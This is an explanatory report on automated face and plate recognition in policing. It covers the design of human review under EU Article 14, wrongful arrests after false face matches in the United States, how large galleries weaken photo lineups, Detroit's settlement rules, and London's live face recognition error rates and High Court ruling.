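Even where the rule applies, it may require little. According to the recital (explanatory text in the Act) published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. The log entry would look the same whether the two people compared carefully or just clicked to confirm.

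Article 14 covers few of the systems behind the American cases. According to examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance, the high-risk list excludes plate readers that identify vehicles, because they look for vehicles and not people. It also excludes software that detects weapons, like the system that flagged a student's bag of Doritos in Baltimore County.

But a provider can't take a face recognition system off the high-risk list just by saying that a person makes the final decision. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but according to the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this exemption does not cover a system that produces a specific recommendation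 or evaluation of a case. If the final guidelines keep this wording, they will close a loophole much like the one Green found in restrictions on "solely" automated decisions.

The duties for face recognition start on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set this date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products covered by EU product safety laws. A system already in use before December 2027 has to comply only if its design then changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that already has face recognition and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

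### Designing the review task

A department can design the review so that it depends less on a person's vigilance. The evidence for the main options is uneven.

| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the machine's answer at first | Automation bias | Experiments in other settings suggest that it can help |
| Add an independent second reviewer | One person's mistakes | No known direct test in policing |
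| Train reviewers | Poor comparison of faces, and automation bias | Helps with comparison, but reduces automation bias only partly |
| Limit the workload | Haste and fatigue | A recognised risk, but no tested limit |
| Give reviewers authority to refuse | Pressure to approve | Necessary, but people often override machines badly |
| Plant test errors | Rare errors, and not knowing how many reviewers miss | No known direct test in policing |

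Hiding the system's answer from reviewers until they have made their own judgment has the best support. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. For a plate, the reviewer could type the characters and state from the photograph without seeing the system's reading, so a misread couldn't influence them. Software could then compare what they typed with the record. This is harder for faces because the reviewer knows the system reported a match for every pair in the queue. To address this, the department could mix in pairs that the system had rejected.

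A second reviewer would catch more errors but also reject more true matches. In the higher band of the face experiment, a single reviewer accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes and both had to confirm a match, they would accept only about 4% of false matches (0.21²) and 45% of true ones (0.67²). But some pairs are hard for everyone, so both effects would be smaller. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer, because they may simply agree with it.

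Training seems to help reviewers compare faces more than it helps them resist a machine's suggestion. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people became more accurate after researchers told them to focus on specific facial features. Explaining the algorithm to reviewers is less promising. Green describes studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors. A provider that adds explanations to comply with Article 14 should therefore test whether they help.

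*VITAL* lists workload among the things that can weaken human review, along with incomplete information and badly placed approval steps. Most volunteers in the face experiment finished their 12 pairs within ten minutes, or at most 50 seconds a pair on average. Plates are quicker to compare than faces, but a lone dispatcher in Oakland would have 29 seconds per alert, which leaves little time to query a database and none for a break. When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the excess should wait or expire without reaching patrol officers.

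Reviewers also need the authority to reject a match, but as the stop in Gunnison showed, a negative result does little good unless it binds the officer on the road. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm. For police alerts, this would give reviewers a reason to approve doubtful matches, since approving them would avoid the paperwork. It would be better to require reviewers to briefly list the checks they made each time they approve a match.

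A department could test how well its review works by putting known false alerts into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they miss 10 out of 100, the true miss rate is probably between about 5% and 17%. The tests should include misreads, plates from the wrong state and records that the entering agency has cleared, because a reviewer who is good at catching one kind of error may never check for another. The tests would also make errors more common in the queue, which might keep reviewers more alert. The software must block a planted alert from leaving the queue even if a reviewer approves it, so that a test can't send officers after a real driver.

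## From a face or vehicle match to an arrest

A plate alert starts from a record of a particular plate, but an investigator with a face from a security video has no name and uses face recognition to get one. Police then have to find out whether the person named is the culprit or just looks like the culprit.

### How a face search works

The investigator supplies a probe image, a picture of the unknown person. Software finds the face in it, turns the features into a string of numbers called a template, and compares it with the template of every photograph in a gallery, usually mugshots, driver's license photos or both. The software returns a candidate list, with the highest similarity scores at the top.

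A face search always ranks someone first, even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. In that case every candidate is innocent, and the first is the one whose photograph the software scores as most similar. If the culprit is in the gallery, a poor probe image can still leave them far down the list. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, over a shop theft after a search of about 49 million images. According to Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, the list had 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth.

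Police often describe the score as a percentage, which makes it sound like a probability. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Florida described a search result as a 93% match to Robert Dillon. The score measures how similar two templates are, not how likely Dillon was to be the suspect. It would be the same whether or not the real suspect's photograph was also in the gallery.

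Suppose ten people in a gallery score 93 or more against a blurry image, and the culprit is one of them. If nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 10% chance of being the culprit. If there is only a 50% chance that the culprit is among the ten, each person's chance falls to 5%.

A higher score from the same software and similar pictures makes a true match more likely, so Dillon's lawyer, Nate Freed Wessler of the ACLU, goes a little too far in calling the 93% figure "meaningless". But an investigator can't turn the score into a probability without knowing how often innocent people score as high and how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search, told Action News Jax that the score is "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". An officer could easily take that to mean the probability that two photographs show the same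 person.

### Why larger galleries return closer lookalikes

The more people a gallery contains, the more likely it is that one of them closely resembles a stranger. At a false match rate of one in a million, the strictest setting in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, a gallery of 24,000 images would produce a false match about once in 40 searches, while a gallery of 49 million would produce an average of 49 false matches per search. Real searches could produce more, because that rate comes from good photographs.

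Argueta and colleagues measured the effect by searching mugshot galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They left the culprit out of each gallery, so the top-ranked match was always an innocent person. On a scale where identical templates score 1, the average similarity between the culprit and this lookalike was 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest.

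Gallery size may not explain the whole increase. The average rose by 0.07 when the gallery grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000 images, but by 0.16 when it grew less than fivefold, from 5,000 to 24,000. The researchers took the largest gallery from a later release of the mugshot collection and used it for only six culprits, so chance or a difference between the releases could have contributed. For example, if a man appeared in the later release under two identities, a photo of him could have been counted as an "innocent lookalike". The researchers cleaned the data, which makes this less likely. The general effect is still well established, and they cite several earlier studies that found it.

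### What happens when the lookalike is in a lineup

Police often show a witness a photo lineup containing the person they have found and fillers, who are people known to be innocent. In July 2026 Argueta and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens when the suspect in the lineup is the top-ranked lookalike from a face search.

The participants, 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, each did six lineups. Before each one, they studied a photograph of the culprit and sorted eight other photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. They had to get this right before continuing, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Five were fillers of medium similarity, and each culprit had a fixed set of them. The other photograph showed either the culprit or the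 lookalike from one of the three galleries.

| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Participants picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as lookalikes from the smaller galleries, and 2.4 times as often as the average filler. In lineups from the smallest gallery, they picked the lookalike only slightly more often than the average filler.

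The result for the largest gallery comes from 104 lineups but only six lookalikes, so one unusually close resemblance could have changed it considerably. The statistical tests also treat several answers from the same student as if they came from different people. All the faces were of Black men. The students had just studied several photographs of each man, which gave them an advantage over a witness who saw him once, weeks earlier. Police galleries can be about 2,000 times as large as the largest in the experiment, so real lookalikes may resemble the culprit much more closely. An examiner usually chooses from the top of the list instead of taking the first face, but the researchers doubt that this helps much, because in a large gallery all the top candidates look more like the culprit.

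They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. When participants picked someone, their average confidence out of ten was 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant, and the averages include people who picked a filler.

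### Why the witness is not independent evidence

A witness who picks an innocent lookalike may be reacting to the same resemblance that put that person at the top of the software's list. The police then seem to have two independent pieces of evidence, the software match and the witness's identification, but both result from the same chance resemblance.

The value of a pick depends on how much more often witnesses pick the culprit than an innocent suspect:

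*odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (chance of picking the culprit ÷ chance of picking an innocent suspect)*

When the lookalike came from a gallery of 500 images, the ratio in the experiment was 55 to 8, or about 6.7. With a gallery of 24,000, it was 55 to 20, or about 2.7. If half of a department's face search leads are right, a pick therefore raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 87% with the smaller gallery and to 73% with the larger one. If one lead in ten is right, a pick raises the probability from 10% to 43% with the smaller gallery and to 23% with the larger one. As the gallery grows and the lookalike becomes harder to tell from the culprit, the ratio approaches one, at which point a pick doesn't change the probability of guilt.

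Dillon's lawyers argue in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a lineup pick "merely repeats" the software's error. This is slightly exaggerated, because a pick still had some value in the experiment, but it may be nearly true for a gallery of tens of millions. A second witness helps less than it seems to, because the same resemblance can fool both.

Using a different photograph of the suspect doesn't solve the problem either. In 2023 a face search led Detroit police to an old booking photo of Porcha Woodruff. They put an old driver's license photo of her in the lineup instead, and the victim still picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit didn't mention a pregnancy.

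Police could also choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, perhaps from the same candidate list. An innocent suspect would then stand out less. But a witness would also find it harder to recognise a guilty suspect, and the lineup still couldn't show whether the culprit was in the gallery. It is better for police to find other evidence before holding a lineup.

### Jalil Richardson's time cards

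Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail because nobody checked in time whether he had been at work. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, told the sheriff's office that a car he had bought from a stranger in a supermarket car park was stolen. According to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, officers compared surveillance footage with Richardson's photo, and his wife says officers told the family he was an 85% match. The buyer then picked him from a photo lineup.

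Richardson's time cards showed him at work nearly 400 miles away when the sale took place. Lancaster (2026) reports in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that a jail in North Carolina held him for 33 days and one in Jacksonville for another 53. Richardson puts the second period at about 50 days. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026 after his lawyer gave them the time cards.

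The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor. It says that the buyer's brother, who was at the sale, also picked Richardson from a lineup, and that both brothers had spent about half an hour with the seller. In a statement published in Action News Jax's *JSO*, the office adds that one judge signed the arrest warrant and a second found probable cause after a hearing where Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again.

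Both identifications followed a search that had chosen Richardson because he resembled the seller. That makes them weaker evidence than two identifications would normally be, even though half an hour with the seller is much more than most witnesses get. The buyer's identification in court added little, because he had already picked Richardson's photograph and could have been remembering the photograph. The office also mentions "other evidence" without saying what it was. The judges' findings didn't protect Richardson, and a judge who sees a match and two witnesses may not realise how closely they are connected.

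Richardson says investigators never contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. They could have done so and then called his employer. A time card isn't perfect proof, since a colleague can clock in for someone, but the employer could also have said who had seen him that day. Police had 33 days to do this before moving him to Jacksonville.

### Robert Dillon's five-hour drive

Police in Jacksonville Beach arrested Robert Dillon over an attempt to lure a child in a McDonald's, although he lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the city. In his complaint, he alleges that the police already had several reasons to doubt the match:

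- The restaurant manager had told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the suspect was a regular customer.
- When O'Connell called him in December 2023, Dillon denied everything, described a scar from his hairline to his nose and offered to cooperate.
- Police searched plate-reader records for Dillon's two vehicles and found neither in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

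O'Connell mentioned none of this in his application for an arrest warrant, according to the complaint, but he told the judge about the 93% match and about the manager, who had picked Dillon from a lineup and written that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the child. The lineup took place more than two months later, and the police never showed the child any photographs.

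The plate-reader result is weak evidence on its own, because Dillon could have come in another car or avoided the cameras. The manager's statement is stronger evidence, because a man who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's. Either the manager was wrong about the suspect or the software matched the wrong man.

Dillon also alleges that the police searched with an officer's photographs of a computer screen showing the footage, when they could have used the video itself. He says they never asked McDonald's for older footage of its regular customer or for the records of the suspect's order, which he believes the man placed online. Those records could have led to the suspect without face recognition.

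O'Connell applied for the warrant on 31 July 2024, after more than six months without an entry in the case file, and a judge signed it the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at his home that August. He spent the night in jail and had to pledge the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The State Attorney's Office told Action News Jax that face recognition by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had helped identify the wrong suspect in both Dillon's case and Richardson's.

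### Angela Lipps and the count of known cases

Angela Lipps was babysitting four young children in Tennessee in July 2025 when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank thefts there. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million. As with Richardson, the first question was whether the suspect had been in the state. Work, phone or bank records are often enough to settle that within days.

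These are among 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face recognition results, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026). News4JAX attributes a figure of "more than two dozen" to Dillon's lawyers, probably a mistake for "more than a dozen", since the ACLU represents Dillon and uses the lower number.

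At least two more cases have come to light since, bringing the total to at least 17. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes how Jacksonville officers arrested a 38-year-old man, called "Nick" in the article. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a check fraud committed at a bank while he was elsewhere.

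The true number is almost certainly higher. Police in Missouri arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on behalf of Maryland police in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. Others may never learn that a face search led the police to them. Like the Institute for Justice's tally of plate-reader cases, the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

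According to Dillon's complaint, a witness picked the innocent person from a photo lineup in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases. This shows that a lineup often fails to catch the mistaken match, though not that half of all such lineups go wrong.

### When the match is a car

A search for a type of car has the same weakness. If the culprit's car didn't pass a camera, the search can still return other cars that fit the description, and searching more cameras returns more of them. As with the dark Ram pickup in Lexington, a car's match to the description is then no further evidence against its owner, even if a witness confirms it.

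In the red Alfa Romeo case listed by the Institute for Justice, Hugo Parra spent nearly a month in jail in San Diego in 2025 because of a match like this. The camera record that led police to him showed a similar red car five miles from the crime within seconds of it. A car would have to travel at 600 miles an hour to cover that distance in 30 seconds, so the record should have ruled out the car on camera as the one at the scene.

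This depends on the recorded times of the crime and the camera sighting both being right. A victim may call the police several minutes after a crime, and a car going 30 miles an hour travels five miles in ten minutes. Before relying on a camera record, an investigator should find out how the police established the time of the crime, check the camera's clock and work out how fast the car would have had to go. These checks take a few minutes, and police could do them for every car that a search returns.

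Next, the investigator should look for details that distinguish the culprit's car from others of the same model, such as part of the plate, a dent or a sticker, and write them down before seeing the search results. Otherwise it is tempting to notice only the details that fit the car the search returned.

### What to check before an arrest

Many police departments, including those in Florence, Kentucky, and Jacksonville Beach, already have a rule that a face match is only a lead. According to Dillon's complaint, the Jacksonville Beach policy doesn't specify what evidence officers must find before they apply for a warrant. An officer can easily believe that a lineup identification proves the match is correct.

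Detroit has more specific rules. In 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by agreeing to new police directives, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The table compares the directives with a procedure based on what went wrong in the cases above.

| Step | What investigators should do | Detroit's rule |
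|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Search with the best copy of the original video, and don't search with a poor image | An examiner must reject an unsuitable image; a second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on any lead |
| Location and alibi | Find out where the candidate was, and compare scars, tattoos and build with the video | Lists phone data and a timeline as possible evidence, but sets no specific duty to look for an alibi |
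| Independent evidence | Find evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance | Required before a photo lineup and before an arrest; a match and a lineup together are not enough |
| Disclosure | Tell the judge how the search worked and what points away from the suspect | A report on the search, with the probe image, its flaws and standard warnings, must accompany a warrant request |
| Approval | Have a supervisor read the evidence before an arrest | Two commanding officers must approve in writing |

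Independent evidence is the hardest part to define. A useful test is whether an innocent lookalike would be more likely than other innocent people to produce it. A lineup pick fails this test because witnesses are more likely to pick a lookalike. Phone records that place the suspect at the scene pass, even if police looked for them only because of the match, because resembling the thief doesn't make someone's phone more likely to be there. Fingerprints and a payment in the suspect's name also pass.

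Detroit's directive gives eyewitness testimony as an example of other evidence. That could mean a neighbour who already knew the suspect and named him before the search, which would be valuable. It could also mean a witness who says the man in the video resembles the suspect, which fails the test. The city should specify which kind of testimony it means.

The alibi check needs its own rule because an investigator can find some support for a match and still miss the evidence against it. A statewide gallery will contain many lookalikes who have never been near the crime, although a candidate who lives hundreds of miles away could have traveled there. Calling the candidate could help a guilty one run or destroy evidence. If that is a real danger, police can begin with employers, travel records or phone data, some of which require a court order. The danger was small with Dillon, whom O'Connell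 called eight months before the arrest.

Detroit's report includes how many other photographs of the candidate are in the gallery and when each was taken. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that if these other photographs rank far below the one that matched, the culprit may not be in the gallery. The report form also has a space for the number of candidates, and it should have one for the chosen candidate's rank, since a judge might give less weight to a match that ranked ninth out of 243.

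The judge should also hear about evidence that conflicts with the match. If O'Connell had reported that the suspect was a regular customer and that Dillon lived 300 miles away, the judge could have asked O'Connell to explain the discrepancy before signing.

The main argument against these rules is that some guilty people will go free. In a case like the car sale in Jacksonville, the police may have only a video and two honest witnesses. Under Detroit's rules they couldn't hold a photo lineup until they had found other evidence, and sometimes they won't find any, which is a real drawback. But after a match the police have a name, which makes other evidence much easier to look for, and if none turns up they have a reason to doubt the match. Indiana accepted the same trade-off. Its law, which took effect in 2026, bars a lineup after a face search unless there is other evidence against the suspect.

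### Detroit since the settlement

Detroit also allows police to run face searches only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion. This rule by itself would have prevented the searches in Richardson's case (a stolen car), Lipps's (bank thefts) and Williams's (shop theft), and apparently in Dillon's (luring). It does not protect people wrongly matched in murder cases, who have more to lose.

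The local news site BridgeDetroit reports 115 search requests in 2020, 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. The share of searches that produce a lead has also fallen, from 60% in 2020 to one of the nine in 2025. Examiners may now be rejecting doubtful matches that they would once have forwarded, but nine searches are too few to tell.

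The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025, 2026) lists no searches that violated policy in 2025 up to 28 December, or from January to mid-February 2026. The department counts its own violations, so these figures show only that it didn't find any. They also cover searches, while most of the new protections apply to what officers do after a search.

The drop in searches makes it hard to tell whether the other rules work. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests from face searches between 2019 and 2023. If it ran about 100 searches a year in that period, that is roughly one wrongful arrest per 170 searches. At nine searches a year, the same error rate would produce one about every 18 years. Detroit could therefore go many years without another known case even if the rules on evidence and lineups had no effect.

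Better evidence may already exist. The settlement required the department to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face search produced a lead and an arrest or warrant followed. The auditors had to record whether there was independent evidence and notify prosecutors of any case without it. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but couldn't immediately provide a summary, and that it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. Publishing the audit would show how often Detroit police had arrested people on a match and a lineup alone. To learn whether the rules have changed that, the department would have to record the same details for every lead since, which would be easy with one lead a year.

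The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the city can't propose weaker rules before then. After that, the police could ask the civilian board that oversees them to relax the rules.

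## Live face recognition against lists of wanted people

Live face recognition uses a camera in a public place and a watchlist of people the police want to find, whereas an investigator's face search starts with a picture of one unknown person. Software compares the face of everyone who walks past the camera with every face on the list, and alerts nearby officers if any pair scores above a threshold.

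Because of the threshold, most people who walk past the camera produce no result, whereas an investigator's search always ranks somebody first. Officers are also near the person flagged and can ask for a name and look at a passport. They can therefore discover a mistake within minutes, but they have little time to check an alert before the person disappears into the crowd.

London's Metropolitan Police, known as the Met, has used live recognition operationally since 2020 and publishes figures on the results.

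### Choosing the list and the threshold

The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the rules the Met adopted in September 2024. At a crime hotspot, police can look for suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, offenders under special supervision to protect the public, and people subject to certain court orders. If police have intelligence that a particular person will be nearby, the list can also include missing people and victims of serious crime, so an alert can be about someone they don't want to arrest.

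In 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists ranged from 13,419 to 19,199 entries, with an average of 15,537. As with an investigator's gallery, a longer list produces more false matches. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system at a threshold of 0.6 and found one false alert per 60,000 passers-by with a list of 1,000 entries, and one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports similar rates for the system used in Essex, with one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800 images and one in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. So before a police force adds thousands of minor offenders to a list of dangerous fugitives, it can estimate how many more innocent people the cameras will flag.

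Live face recognition needs an extremely strict match threshold. A false match rate of one in a million, the strictest setting in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, would be too high to be useful on a London street. Comparing three million passers-by with a list of average length takes about 47 billion comparisons, which at that rate would produce about 47,000 false alerts. The Met had ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, when it scanned slightly more than three million faces.

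The Met used a threshold of 0.60 from January 2020 until mid-2024, then raised it to 0.62 on 11 July and 0.64 two weeks later. These values are meaningful only for one vendor's software. The Essex test used a threshold of 55. A force that copied a threshold from either into a different system would not know what error rate to expect.

Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more wanted people. In the Essex test, the software recognised between 86% and 94% of listed people, depending on the demographic group. The Met can't count its misses on the street, because its system immediately deletes the template of anyone who doesn't match. National guidance requires this deletion, according to a document published by the UK Parliament, and it is an important protection for the millions of people the police aren't looking for. A force can still measure misses by adding volunteers' photographs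 to the list and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

When the system sends an alert, officers compare the two images and decide what to do. Under the Met's policy, a stop must not follow automatically, but officers should generally approach the person. The policy also requires more than the alert before officers arrest, search or detain anyone. As an exception, if a person doesn't cooperate and an officer honestly believes an arrest or detention is necessary before further checks are possible, the checks can come afterwards.

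### London's error figures

The Met's results can be stated as false alerts per face scanned or as the share of alerts that were false. The table combines figures from Holgate and Farbey with those in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The last period in the table includes the period before it.

| Period | Threshold | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
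|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, raised to 0.64 in July | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None | 0 of 453 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.64 | About 1 in 300,000 | At most about 1% |

The 1% is an upper limit because the Met's announcement gives the number of arrests, 962, but not the number of alerts. If each arrest followed a different correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, including the ten false ones. The real share of false alerts is probably lower. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports a share of 0.56% for most of 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020.

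At the error rate of early 2024, three million faces would have produced about 90 false alerts instead of ten. The higher threshold most likely explains the improvement, although the Met changed its rules on who could be listed at nearly the same time. The perfect record in late 2024 was partly luck. Even if 0.56% of alerts were false in the long run, 453 alerts in a row would all be correct about 8% of the time.

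Police usually quote false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which the Met gives as 0.0003%. This is the chance that someone walking past will be wrongly flagged. Critics have more often quoted false alerts as a share of all alerts. In early 2024, the same system wrongly flagged one in 33,435 faces, and one in 48 of its alerts was false. An officer deciding how to approach someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus the precision.

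A system can have a low rate of false matches per face scanned even when a large share of its alerts are wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial on London's railways and had one false match, a lower rate per face than the Met's. But face recognition led directly to no arrests in the trial, and if the false match was the only alert, every alert was wrong.

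The Met now does well on both measures, and critics have shifted to other objections. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, pointed out that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's accuracy figures can still be right, because the software can correctly recognise someone who is on the list for another reason. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were presumably complying, and none of those stops would count as a false alert.

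### Eight of the ten false alerts were of Black people

According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Eight out of ten is a large imbalance, even in such a small sample. If 30% of the people who passed the cameras were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people would be about 0.16%. That chance rises above 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if close to half of the passers-by were Black. The Met may have compared something else, such as the share of each group's alerts that were false. But what matters to a Black Londoner walking past is the risk of being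 wrongly flagged, and the imbalance there is hard to explain as chance unless the crowds' ethnic makeup was very different from London's.

London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) presents a Green Party member's finding that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. Location probably explains only part of the racial imbalance, because an area can have an above-average Black population and still be well under half Black.

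The makeup of the watchlist may explain more of the racial disparity in false matches. Software is more likely to confuse two people of the same ethnicity, sex and age than two people who differ in all three. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, each Black passer-by is more likely to be falsely matched, even if the software tells Black people apart as well as it tells white people apart.

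The software could also be less accurate for some groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found significantly more false matches for Black people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58. At 0.60 to 0.62 there were eight false matches and no significant imbalance. At 0.64 and above there were none, even with 178,000 images on the list. This is good evidence that false matches are rare at a threshold of 0.64, but with none to compare, the test is weak evidence that those that do occur affect all groups equally. The Met's street cameras have since scanned enough people to produce some false matches.

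The right remedy depends on the cause. A higher match threshold would reduce all false alerts. A shorter or differently chosen list would help if the list is the problem, while moving the cameras would only change who bears the risk. To tell the causes apart, the Met would need to publish the ethnic composition of each watchlist and an estimate of who passed the cameras. Officers could make that estimate by counting a sample of passers-by, without keeping any face data.

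Essex Police paused its live cameras to investigate potential accuracy and bias risks it had identified, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. In the Essex test, the software recognised 94% of the Black men on the list and 86% of the white men, though the laboratory found that ethnicity made no statistically significant difference. If such a gap were real, wanted Black men would be more likely to be caught than wanted white men. This problem is separate from false alerts and could exist in a system that never produced any.

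### Shaun Thompson's stop and the court's ruling

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after a face recognition camera wrongly matched him with his brother. Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of gangs. A court had issued a warrant for his brother's arrest for breaching bail, after an allegation that the brother had seriously injured Thompson.

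The officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone, and they let him go after looking at the information about his brother in the national police database.

The threshold was still 0.60 then, and a higher one might have prevented the alert. But close relatives will always be among the hardest people for software to tell apart, and officers comparing two photographs will have the same trouble, so more photographs won't help much. Police could instead add details to the watchlist entry that a brother is unlikely to share, such as a scar, a tattoo or a date of birth, and have officers check those first. They could also decide in advance what proof is enough to end a stop. The officers already had doubts, and a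 passport photograph and a different first name should have been enough to end this stop without fingerprints.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met in court. The Met then replaced its policy and settled Thompson's claim about the stop, so the trial concerned only the new rules of September 2024. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 (summary of the judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026).

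The question was whether the policy gives officers so much discretion that it fails to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against police in South Wales because their rules didn't make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's new rules still let it put cameras in almost any busy place. Their expert estimated that 85% of London lay in a crime hotspot or near enough to one for the policy to allow cameras there. The expert later put the figure at 62%, counting only roads. The Met replied that the hotspots where cameras could physically operate covered only 7.6% of the city.

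The judges found these percentages irrelevant, because the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear or arbitrary. They were satisfied with the policy because it limits the purposes of a deployment, the people on the list and the locations, and because a senior officer must judge each deployment proportionate before it goes ahead.

The Met's commissioner called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety" in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, but the judges considered only whether the policy has the quality of law, as Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that live recognition is disproportionate or that it breaches the police's equality duty, so the court did not decide whether it is accurate enough or whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The court also did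 not approve of Thompson's stop, which happened under the old policy. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

### When the entry on the list is wrong

Police in Buenos Aires used live face recognition to look for fugitives. In 2019 they detained Guillermo Ibarrola for days because of a wrong database entry. Better face matching would not have prevented his detention. A court later ruled against the system.

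The Met's error figures might not include a case like his. Holgate and Farbey describe a false alert as one that matches an innocent person to someone on the watchlist. If police have listed the wrong person, or failed to remove someone whose warrant a court has withdrawn, the software matches the face correctly and the alert looks like a success. The 161 false alerts in Los Angeles were of this kind. The 0.0003% rate therefore measures only mistaken face matches, and the Met could have a low rate and still stop people because of bad records.

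The arrest figures give only a hint of how common arrests on invalid warrants are. By October 2025, live recognition had led to more than 1,400 arrests in London, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested. Any arrests on invalid warrants would be among the remaining 400 or so, but that group may also include people who were returned to court without a new charge and people whose cases were still open. The Met could publish how many people it released because the warrant or order behind the alert was no longer in force.

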